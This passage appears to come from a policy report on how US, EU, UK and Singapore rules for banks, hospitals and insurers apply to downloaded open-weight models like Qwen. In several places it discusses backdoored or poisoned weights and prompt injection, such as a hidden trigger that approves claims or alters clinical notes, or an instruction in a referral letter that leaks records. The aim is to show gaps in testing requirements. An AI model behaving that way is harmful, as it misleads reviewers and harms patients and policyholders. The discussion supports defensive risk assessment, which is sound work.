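On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners named after the Trump administration's new official term for AI. Banks don't have to follow it, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess themselves. It is still the best available indication of what a national bank's examiner might ask about a language model, because the OCC (2026) says it applies more to generative and agentic systems than to the models SR 26-2 covers.

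The OCC wants a bank's controls to depend more on what could go wrong than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, it says a simple rule-based program authorized to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By that standard, a bank might use an open-weight model for internal drafting after fairly light checks, but should examine the same model much more closely before letting it move money.

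Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the framework, lists provenance among the factors a bank may weigh when classifying a use, alongside how far the action can be reversed and how sensitive the data is. A bank's inventory may link each system's permitted uses to its provenance and its owner. Cybersecurity controls may extend to the integrity of the model, and the range and rigour of testing may depend on how material the use is. Almost every verb in the summary is "may" or "could". An examiner can cite the framework when asking where a model came from, but a bank that cannot answer has not broken a rule for that reason alone.

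For state-chartered banks, the association of state supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers in September that examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, so these materials may reach more institutions than the OCC's framework, though generally smaller ones.

The OCC, the Fed and the FDIC also promised in April to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. The request would only collect views, and any new guidance would take longer.

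Meanwhile, regulators have been questioning banks privately. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described written and verbal discussions in June, in which officials wanted to learn how banks were using AI and were not yet prescribing anything. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

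### Is a download a "business arrangement", and with whom?

The 2023 interagency guidance on third parties does not exclude generative AI, but it applies only where the bank has a business arrangement with another party. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say such an arrangement can exist "by contract or otherwise".

Suppose a bank analyst downloads a 4-bit version of Qwen from Hugging Face to a bank server and uses it to summarise loan files. At least three outsiders had a part in supplying that model: Alibaba trained it, someone known only by a username compressed and uploaded it, and Hugging Face delivered it.

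The bank arguably has an arrangement with Alibaba, because the agencies defined the term broadly, the bank holds a licence from the company, and it now depends on the company's work. But Alibaba does not know about the bank, and the guidance's examples, such as outsourced services, referral arrangements and joint ventures, all involve mutual dealings. The view that there is no arrangement seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the agencies have not settled the point, and a cautious bank would not rely heavily on that reading.

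Of the three, Hugging Face most clearly counts as a third party, particularly if the bank has a paid account. But by investigating Hugging Face, the bank would learn about the security of the delivery service and very little about the model. The uploader poses the greatest risk, and is also the party the bank can find out least about.

In practice the label matters less than it seems, because the bank answers for the loan decisions either way. What it decides is mostly which department's procedure applies. If a bank chooses to put the download through the procedure, the stages lead to some definite decisions:

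- **Planning.** The 2023 guidance calls for closer oversight of "critical activities", those whose failure could expose the bank to significant risk or seriously affect customers. The bank should settle at this point whether loan summaries count. If the summaries feed credit decisions, they probably do.
- **Due diligence.** The bank can find out almost nothing about the uploader, and this is a good reason to reject that copy. It can download Alibaba's own release and compress it in-house, which removes one unknown party at the cost of some engineering time.
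- **Contract.** With no terms to negotiate, the bank should record that it carries the losses a supplier might otherwise have shared.
- **Monitoring.** The bank should name the person who will watch for published findings about this version of Qwen.
- **Termination.** The bank should decide beforehand which findings would make it switch the model off, and who may do so on a weekend.

This work is sensible, but most of it produces records about the model's context rather than the model itself. Only due diligence could include testing the weights, and the agencies did not explain how to test them.

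The replacement guidance that the agencies proposed in September would make some of this easier. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank could accept a young financial technology company that cannot offer a long record or an on-site visit, if other factors compensate. The same reasoning would apply to a model developer that answers no questions, provided the bank had tested the model thoroughly. Examiners would defer to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Banks could also pool their work through a consortium, which suits open weights unusually well. Every bank that downloads a given release has an identical file, so one careful examination could serve them all until they fine-tune it.

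The proposal's definition of a higher-risk relationship also fits downloaded models badly. It would depend on what could happen if the relationship were disrupted, such as a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. A downloaded model is hard to disrupt, and the danger is that it keeps working while giving bad answers. A bank that applied the definition literally could rank its most consequential model as low risk. The agencies can fix this before they finalize the guidance, and Newsroom America reports that they plan to rescind the 2023 text only once the new guidance is final.

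### Treasury's framework and New York's cybersecurity rule

The US Treasury released a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on February 19, 2026. It sets out 230 control objectives on governance, validation, monitoring and third-party risk, according to Abacus' *AI regulation update 2026* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Abacus, a compliance newsletter, predicts that auditors will come to treat it as their standard. This is plausible, though compliance newsletters have a commercial interest in such predictions. For a bank with downloaded weights, the validation objectives are likely to be more useful than the third-party ones, because a bank can validate a model without anyone else's cooperation.

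New York's Department of Financial Services has a binding cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, for the banks and insurers it licenses. The last requirements from the regulation's 2023 amendments took effect in November 2025. In an October 2024 letter, the department explained how the existing rules apply to AI-related cybersecurity risks, but it added no new ones.

Part 500's section on third parties has the same gap as the federal security guidelines. It covers outsiders who provide services and have access to the institution's non-public information, so it does not cover the developer of a downloaded model. But another section requires procedures for assessing or testing the security of "externally developed applications" that the institution uses. That duty applies to software developed outside the institution, whether or not there is a contract. On any natural reading, a language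 model together with the program that runs it is an externally developed application.

The institution must therefore take some steps before it relies on a downloaded model, but how much it must do is open to argument. A conventional security test would cover the program, its connections and the file format, and a bank could complete it without checking whether the weights contain a backdoor.

### The EU, the UK and Singapore

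The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It is binding and covers all information technology, so it applies to generative AI without mentioning it. Its best-known duties require a firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, include certain terms in them, and plan its exit from suppliers that support important functions. These duties apply to technology services provided "on an ongoing basis". That description clearly covers a cloud-hosted model, but it hardly fits the same model downloaded once from a developer who provides nothing afterwards.

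DORA also imposes duties that apply even when there is no supplier. A firm must identify its software assets and test them, and the law's list of possible tests includes open-source analyses and, where feasible, source code reviews. A more detailed regulation under DORA requires firms to test proprietary software before deployment and, where feasible, source code from open-source projects. Model weights don't fit clearly into either category, because they are not source code and a publicly licensed model is not obviously proprietary software. A supervisor could still object if a bank tested nothing for that reason, because the general duty to manage technology risk covers whatever is running on the bank's systems.

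The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) comes closest to addressing downloaded models directly. Its 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing and third-party risk, SS2/21, gives off-the-shelf machine-learning models and open-source software as examples of third-party arrangements that are not outsourcing. This makes it much harder for a British bank than an American one to argue that a downloaded model involves no third party. The PRA expects controls to be proportionate to the risk and, for material arrangements, as robust as those for outsourcing.

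The PRA's other statement, SS1/23 on model risk, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Unlike the American wording, its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it can cover a model that writes text, and it has no exclusion for generative AI. Under SS1/23, banks should make sure that vendor models have been validated as strictly as their own, and should also validate their own use of them. No vendor can give that assurance for a downloaded model, so the bank has to do all the validation itself. Supervisory statements set expectations and are not strictly rules, but British banks generally expect to be held to them.

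The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025, with comments due by the end of January 2026. The draft would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI, judge how material each use is, and apply controls throughout the system's life, including when the AI comes from a third party. Guidelines of this type are not legally binding, but MAS considers them when it assesses an institution.

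An earlier MAS paper, from December 2024, describes banks doing extra "compensatory testing" when a third party will not reveal enough about its model. This approach also suits downloaded weights. For a hospital or bank that has only the model files, extra testing is better than sending a questionnaire to a developer who will not reply, though it works only if the tests can find what the developer has not disclosed.

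### Credit scoring and insurance pricing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI by use. The uses it classes as high-risk include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, except when the AI is used to detect financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A model that answers questions about branch opening hours is in neither group.

The loan-summary tool is a harder case. The Act exempts some systems that only do a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but never those that profile individuals. A tool that condenses the facts in a file might be exempt. If it also described the applicant as reliable or risky, a lender would struggle to claim the exemption.

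Under the EU AI Act, a bank that builds a scoring system around downloaded weights and uses it under its own name becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. One duty addresses the hazards of weights more specifically than anything in the American texts. High-risk systems must have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", meaning tampering with pre-trained components, such as backdooring a base model. The Act does not name a test or set a pass mark, and "where appropriate" is open to interpretation, but a lender with no measures against poisoned weights would find it hard to show that it had complied.

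The Act's open-source exemptions do not remove these duties. A system released under a free and open-source licence is generally exempt, but the exemption ends when someone puts the system into service for a high-risk use. Developers of open general-purpose models are also exempt from preparing some of the documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, though they must still publish a summary of their training content. This documentation exemption does not apply to the largest models, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A lender may therefore be entitled to more information about a very large open-weight model than about a small one.

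In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said a licence does not count as free and open-source if it restricts commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. That could exclude the new Chinese licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate their own terms.

The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, setting out the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, this requires a bank that builds a credit-scoring system on Qwen to have a written agreement with Alibaba. It is hard to see how a small lender would get one, or how a developer could sign one with every lender that downloaded its files.

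The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Act as passed also set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for credit scoring and insurance pricing, so a lender should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

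| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it cover generative AI? | Does it ask for a test of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2, OCC 2026-13) | No | No | Validation of covered vendor models; no test for planted behaviour |
| US third-party guidance (2023) | No | Yes, if a third-party relationship exists | Not specifically |
| OCC examiner framework (2026) | No; written for examiners | Yes | Provenance and model integrity are considerations; testing depends on the use |
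| US information security guidelines | Yes | Yes, when customer information is at risk | Tests of key controls, not of weights as such |
| Treasury's AI framework (2026) | No | Yes | Has objectives on validation and monitoring |
| New York's Part 500 | Yes, for licensed firms | Yes, as software | A security assessment of outside applications |
| EU's DORA | Yes | Yes, as technology | Software testing; how it applies to weights is unclear |
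| UK's SS1/23 and SS2/21 | Supervisory expectations | Yes | Validation by the bank; no specific test for backdoors |
| Singapore's proposed AI guidelines | No | Yes | Testing in proportion to the risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, once they apply | Yes, for the listed uses | Measures against poisoned components "where appropriate"; no named test |

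## What do the rules for hospitals and insurers require?

Hospitals and insurers face the same difficulty as banks because most rules on suppliers assume that the supplier handles data or signs a contract. American hospitals answer mainly to federal health agencies, and insurers to state regulators. Some of their guidance comes closer to addressing downloaded weights than US banking guidance does, but the most specific parts are voluntary.

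### HIPAA and the missing business associate

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on patient privacy. Its Security Rule applies to hospitals, health insurers and their business associates. A business associate is an outside company, such as a billing service, that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient information on a hospital's behalf. Before sharing data with one, the hospital must sign an agreement that limits what the company may do with the data. The company must also protect the data, report breaches and bind its own subcontractors to the same terms. The Security Rule also places duties directly on business associates, including analyzing risks and, as The HIPAA Journal notes, giving their whole workforce security training.

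If a hospital runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba is not a business associate, because it never receives patient information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, likewise does not treat a company that supplies ordinary software as a business associate if the company has no access to patient data. The hospital may therefore have nobody to sign a business associate agreement with. If the hospital rents its servers from a cloud company, that company is a business associate, but it can promise only to protect the data.

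The missing agreement matters little for privacy, because its purpose is to control an outsider who holds the data, and no outsider does when a hospital hosts the model itself. Some hospitals struggle to get such agreements anyway. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from an industry coalition that advises the US government, lists AI vendors' refusal to sign them among the risks hospitals face. A hospital that can't get one might protect its patients' data better by hosting a model itself.

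The Security Rule still requires the hospital to do an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information, and then to reduce those risks to a reasonable level. The hospital must also re-evaluate its security when its operations change, and adding a model that reads patient records is plainly such a change. The risk assessment should cover prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a referral letter could make the model send patient records elsewhere.

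HIPAA is less help when a model writes something false. The Security Rule defines integrity as data not having been altered or destroyed without authorization. A dictation model that accidentally drops a "not" makes the record inaccurate, but it's hard to call this an unauthorized alteration. A backdoor that reversed the meaning of one consultant's notes would fit the definition better, though the hospital would have to know about the backdoor to tell the two cases apart. HHS does not prescribe a method for the risk analysis, so a hospital could complete one without testing the weights.

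HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. According to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, it would require inventories of technology assets and, at least once a year, written verification from business associates that they have certain safeguards in place. For self-hosted weights, the inventory would be more useful than the verification, because it would have to include free downloads, while the verification would add nothing where there is no business associate. HHS has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that only the less controversial parts will survive. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime.

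### When the software becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Alibaba offers Qwen as a general-purpose model, so Qwen is not a device merely because it can answer medical questions. If a company builds Qwen into a product for reading chest X-rays, that product is a device, and the FDA directs its questions to the company.

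In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including administrative tools and some decision support for clinicians. Decision support qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
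- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

A tool that only writes down what the doctor and patient said normally stays outside FDA regulation. The Health Sector Coordinating Council puts ambient listening tools, which draft notes from a recorded visit, in this unregulated group. If such a tool began adding its own diagnoses, its maker could keep it outside regulation only by showing that doctors could check the basis for them, which is difficult because a language model's explanations can be unreliable. A tool that checked the sound of a patient's cough for pneumonia could not qualify for this exclusion,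 because it would be analysing a signal.

For medical devices, the FDA has long-standing guidance on off-the-shelf software, meaning generally available components whose development the device maker does not fully control. Downloaded weights fit that description well. Under the guidance, the device maker should identify the component and its version, explain its function in the device, show by testing that it works, and track which version is in use. For higher-risk devices, the FDA also recommends that the maker audit the component developer's methods, and warns that the component may be unsuitable if no audit is possible. A company that downloads weights from a public repository will rarely find a developer willing to be audited. If reviewers applied this advice strictly, it would keep many open-weight models out of the riskiest devices.

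Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, along with a component list that includes open-source parts. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA named data poisoning as one of the threats makers should address, but left the choice of tests to them.

The FDA also normally requires a new review when a device changes significantly, including when its model changes. A maker can avoid this by getting approval in advance for a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what effect they could have. Downloaded models help here because their files are fixed. But a plan to retrain a model each year on new scans would probably not cover replacing Qwen with Llama, since almost everything the FDA had reviewed about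 the model would be different.

These duties fall on manufacturers. It is less clear whether they apply to a hospital that builds a diagnostic tool for its own patients and never sells it. The FDA exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make solely for their own practice, but a hospital system with thirty sites would have a weak claim to that exemption.

### Health record rules and anti-discrimination duties

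Most American hospitals keep patient records in software certified under a federal programme run by ASTP/ONC, a part of HHS. Developers of certified software have had to give users detailed information about any predictive decision support tool they supply with it, including AI tools, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). This information, which ASTP/ONC calls an AI "model card", includes the tool's purpose, its training data and its performance in testing.

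ASTP/ONC has since proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, including the one that contains the model card requirements. The agency's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The proposal would also remove related risk-management requirements. Hospitals should check the current text of the criterion before they count on receiving a model card.

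Even in its full form, the requirement does little to help a hospital assess downloaded weights. It applies to tools that the record developer supplies, so a model the hospital installs itself comes without a card. If the record developer built its tool on someone else's weights, the card can describe the original training only as far as the weights' developer has published it. Still, if the card had no information about training data, the hospital would at least learn that its vendor didn't know either. Without the requirement, the hospital has to ask.

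Hospitals have a separate duty not to discriminate. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. HHS regulations issued in 2024 require a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its patient care decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These requirements took effect in May 2025.

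An older risk calculator has a fixed list of inputs that a hospital can read. A language model takes in the whole record, which usually states the patient's age and sex and often reveals more, so a hospital should assume that the model can use all of it. A sensitivity test that changes only the patient's sex, for example, would help show whether the model uses that detail. Sensitivity tests might also expose a crude planted bias, but only if the tester happened to vary the detail that triggers it.

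### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance in September 2025. Their recommendations include a governance policy, checks for bias, continuing quality monitoring, staff training, and confidential reporting of AI safety incidents. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation.

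Incident reporting could be more valuable for open weights than for most software. To a single hospital, an AI-generated note that reverses a doctor's meaning looks like an ordinary error. If ten hospitals running identical weights reported such errors, somebody might notice that they always followed a particular phrase. The reports would have to name the exact model, so hospitals would have to know which one they were running.

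The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, published in April 2026, is also voluntary but covers technical risks in much more detail. It describes seven phases, from deciding whether a hospital needs AI to retiring the product. Before signing a contract, the hospital should ask for a list of the product's models and other AI components, and ask how the vendor checks its own suppliers. Suggested contract terms include 30 days' notice of non-critical updates and the right to delay or reject them. Hospitals should also review products they already own, because vendors have added AI to medical devices and record systems through routine updates that did not trigger a new assessment.

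The Council is unusually direct about hidden behaviour. It warns that conventional code analysis is insufficient because AI vulnerabilities are "often behavioral, not syntactic", and tells hospitals to consider whether someone could have manipulated a model's training data to introduce backdoors. It suggests tracking where data came from, vetting data suppliers, comparing outputs with trusted sources and isolating the system, but does not recommend any particular test for finding a backdoor. For note-drafting tools, it warns of instructions hidden in speech and recommends checking AI-written notes before they enter the patient's record.

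However, the guide covers vendor products and expressly excludes AI that a hospital develops internally, which it says needs a separate governance framework. A hospital that downloads Qwen and connects it to its own dictation system has probably built an internal application, so the guide, the most relevant advice in American health care, does not formally apply to it. The hospital can still use the guide's threat-modelling advice, because the risks are the same.

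### A hospital that drafts its own clinical notes

Suppose a hospital runs Qwen on its own servers to turn recorded visits into draft notes, which doctors correct and sign. HIPAA requires a risk analysis that covers the recordings, the transcripts, the model and the software around it, and the hospital must keep the documentation for six years. The hospital doesn't need a business associate agreement for the model, and no one is required to give it a model card. The FDA would probably not treat the tool as a medical device as long as it only records what people said. Whether Section 1557 applies depends on whether the drafts support clinical decisions. A cautious hospital would assume they do, since the next doctor will rely on the note.

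The hospital therefore has to produce nearly all the evidence itself. It should be able to show which files it downloaded and from whom, what it changed, how the model performed on the hospital's own recordings, and who approved the tool. A regulator investigating a data leak would ask for the risk analysis, while a lawyer for an injured patient would care more about the test results and how carefully the doctor read the draft.

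None of the binding rules requires the hospital to search for hidden behaviour. HIPAA's risk analysis comes closest. In that analysis, a hospital might reasonably list a backdoor as a threat to confidentiality, then decide to block the model's internet access instead of looking for the backdoor. Blocking access would be a good defence against data leaks, but it would not stop a voice trigger from changing the meaning of a consultant's notes, and a tired doctor signing thirty drafts might miss the change. Checking a sample of signed notes against the recordings would be a better safeguard, but HIPAA does not require that either.

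### What state regulators expect of insurers

American states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A model bulletin has no effect until a state's regulator issues it, and this one mostly explains how existing insurance laws apply to AI. As of May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it (NAIC, 2026). The NAIC listed California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own rules or guidance.

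Regulators expect each insurer to have a written AI programme that covers governance, risk management, internal controls and vendors, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025). For third-party systems, the NAIC bulletin covers due diligence, testing, documentation, audit rights, cooperation with regulators, data practices and continuing monitoring, according to Coverager, an insurance trade publication. The bulletin calls for contract terms on audits and cooperation only where they are appropriate and available. An insurer that downloads weights can therefore truthfully say that no such terms were available, but it still has to do due diligence.

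The NAIC also defines a third party broadly, as an organization other than the insurer that provides "services, data, or other resources related to AI", which surely include model weights. The definition does not depend on a contract, a payment or access to customer data, so it covers Alibaba more clearly than HIPAA or the American banking texts do. An insurer could hardly exclude the developer of an open-weight model from its programme just because the two had never dealt with each other.

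In 2025 there did not yet appear to be significant enforcement in the adopting states, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*. That may change once examiners have a common set of questions. The NAIC has been developing one, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool), and twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. The NAIC published the fifth draft at the end of August and aimed to adopt a final version at its Fall National Meeting.

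NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains the full draft, which has four optional questionnaires. Exhibit A covers how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what, and lets the examiner request an inventory of models. Exhibit B covers governance, including how the insurer tests systems that vendors supply. For individual high-risk models, Exhibit C covers the name and version, who developed the model, whether the insurer can modify it, its known limitations, and how and when the insurer last tested it. Exhibit D covers the kinds of data that went into a model, from weather to medical records.

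An insurer running a downloaded model could answer most of Exhibit C but would struggle with Exhibit D, which covers data used to train or test a model. The insurer can describe only its own fine-tuning data, because it cannot know whether Qwen's training text included criminal records or social media posts about individuals. Under the instructions, insurers leave a row blank if they did not use that type of data, so a blank could mean either that the developer did not use it or that the insurer does not know. A careful insurer would add a note to explain which.

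Exhibit C lists drift, accuracy, unfair trade practices, unfair discrimination and declining performance as examples of what to test for. None of the four exhibits includes a question about whether a model might behave differently under a hidden condition (a backdoor). An examiner could still ask about backdoors, because the list is only illustrative and states may add questions, but an insurer preparing its answers from the draft would have no reason to expect this.

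### Oversight of the vendors themselves

The NAIC is also trying to give regulators direct access to the companies that supply insurers with data and models. Its *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) covered pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization reviews, marketing and fraud detection. According to Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026), the framework would have required certain vendors to register before insurers could use their products for these purposes, and commenters raised significant concerns about that requirement.

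The next draft was much narrower. NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), released in July, would make registration voluntary and limit the first phase to pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home cover. Vendors that register would describe their models' purpose, inputs, limitations and validation, report material changes, and have a senior leader attest every year that the models comply with insurance law. A regulator could bar insurers from using a model if its vendor withheld information. According to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the framework was still a draft in August, when the working group heard comments on it.

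Even if the states adopt it, this framework would seldom cover the developer of an open-weight model. It defines model vendors by reference to pricing and underwriting models, and Alibaba doesn't offer Qwen as either. A software company that fine-tuned Qwen to recommend accepting or declining applicants would be a vendor under the draft. Regulators could question that company about its model, but it could not tell them much about Qwen's original training.

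New York's Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, sets out how insurers should use AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. The insurer remains responsible for the vendor tools it uses and should not simply accept a vendor's assurance that its product does not discriminate. The letter doesn't cover claims, but the duty under Part 500 to assess externally developed applications applies to claims software.

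Many other states have laws that follow the NAIC's model law on insurance data security. The model law has a similar provision on outside applications, which applies where the insurer's own risk assessment makes it appropriate. Like Part 500, that provision could cover a downloaded language model but would not require anyone to look for hidden behaviour in its weights.

A binding governance regulation in Colorado requires insurers to document and oversee their use of outside consumer data, and of algorithms and predictive models that use such data, including those from vendors. It aims to prevent unfair discrimination. The regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to private car and health insurers since October 2025. A claims tool would probably be covered if it used credit data, but might not be if it used only the claim file.

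The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI governance and risk management in August 2025. It covers insurance uses of AI that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which generally includes handling claims. EIOPA wrote the opinion for national supervisors to explain how existing insurance law applies. It therefore creates no new duties, but European insurers can expect supervisors to use it. Under the opinion, insurers should match their controls to the risk and attend to fairness, data governance, records, explainability, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

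EIOPA holds insurers responsible for the AI systems they use, whoever developed them. It recognizes that suppliers may withhold information, and expects insurers to compensate through contract terms, audits or their own testing. Testing is the most promising of these when the supplier knows little about the underlying weights.

### An insurer whose claims vendor uses an open-weight model

Suppose an American car insurer buys a product that summarises each claim file and recommends whether to pay. The vendor fine-tuned a compressed copy of Qwen on old claims and runs it on a cloud service. The insurer has a contract with the vendor but doesn't know that the product uses Qwen.

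State laws on unfair claims practices apply to the insurer's decisions however it reaches them. In states that have adopted the NAIC bulletin, regulators will also expect the insurer to include the product in its AI programme and carry out due diligence on the vendor. The July draft on vendor oversight would not help, because its first phase leaves out claims. A health insurer would also have duties under HIPAA. The vendor would be its business associate, and the cloud company would be a business associate too because it handles patient data for the vendor. Alibaba would still not be a business associate. A European insurer would need to consider EIOPA's opinion and DORA's technology rules.

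An examiner using Exhibit C would ask for the model's name, version and developer, and the vendor's name where applicable. The insurer might give only the product's and vendor's names, believing that was a full answer. To give a better answer, it needs a contract that requires the vendor to identify the base model, the source of the files and any later replacement. According to NAIC minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that vendor contracts may be the only source of testing rights and notice of updates, and that these can be much harder to obtain than other controls.

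The evidence is more scattered than in the hospital's case:

| Evidence | Hospital hosting its own model | Insurer with a vendor's product |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model and version it is, and where the files came from | The hospital, if it kept a record of the download | The vendor; the insurer only if the vendor discloses it |
| The weights, for direct testing | The hospital | The vendor or its host |
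| Fine-tuning data and test results | The hospital | The vendor |
| Performance on the institution's own cases | The hospital | The insurer, if it runs its own tests |
| Assessment of risks to personal data | The hospital | The insurer, drawing partly on the vendor's answers |
| How the developer trained the original model | The developer | The developer |

Imsirovic said that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He said human review works only if the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. He also described summaries for claims adjusters as a common use of AI. A backdoor that recommended payment whenever a claim contained a certain phrase would be hard for a reviewer to catch. Auditing paid claims as well as refused ones might eventually expose the pattern. An insurer that investigates only complaints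 would miss it, because claimants who were paid would not complain.

No rule that applies to this insurer requires it or its vendor to look for such a backdoor. The insurer can ask for a search under its contract with the vendor, which is probably its best option because the vendor has the files. It would need to know what a search could find before paying for one. Imsirovic also warned that many insurers may depend on the same provider, so that one weakness affects them all at once. If several claims vendors have built on the same open-weight model, an insurer that switches between them may still be using the same weights.

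## Does it matter which country the weights come from?

The insurer in the last example might be alarmed to learn that its claims product runs on a Chinese model, but it would still have to identify the specific risks. Policyholders' data might go to China, the developer might have to obey the Chinese government, American law might restrict the model, or the developer might change its terms or stop publishing new versions. How much each of these risks matters depends on who runs the model.

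| Concern | Developer's own app or API | Weights on the institution's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | The developer receives every prompt | The developer receives nothing, unless the surrounding software lets the model connect to the internet |
| Developer answerable to a foreign state | The state could demand the data or have the model changed at any time | The state could have influenced training, but cannot change a copy already downloaded |
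| Legal exposure | Rules on dealing with the developer and on sending data abroad | Rules on using the model, at present mainly in government work |
| Dependence on the supplier | The developer can raise prices or end access overnight | The existing copy keeps working, but later versions may have worse terms or never appear |

### What self-hosting changes

Self-hosting deals best with the concern about data. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data", CyberScoop reported. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines doesn't use the website or app and sends DeepSeek no data. Airbnb told Reuters that using US-based providers keeps its data "separate and protected", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose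 Chinese AI use*.

The developer's ties to its government are harder to escape. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and its partner committee argued that Chinese law compels developers to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. A developer that holds a bank's prompts might therefore have to hand them over. If the bank hosts the model itself, the developer has no prompts to give, but the authorities could still ask the developer to alter a model before release. Nobody has shown that such a request has produced a backdoor, although Chinese rules on political content shape what the models write. Downloaded weights don't change, so the bank faces the risk of an altered model only when it downloads a new version.

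Dependence grows more slowly. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees say state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses while they win customers. They also say the developers have now begun to charge, and cite the new licences for large commercial users.

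A new licence does not normally apply to copies already downloaded. The Apache 2.0 licence grants perpetual, irrevocable copyright permission, so a bank that follows its terms can keep using a model it received under that licence. The next version may have different conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. A large insurer's app could pass the revenue threshold. American developers set conditions too. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Whoever approves an upgrade should read the new licence and keep a copy with the files.

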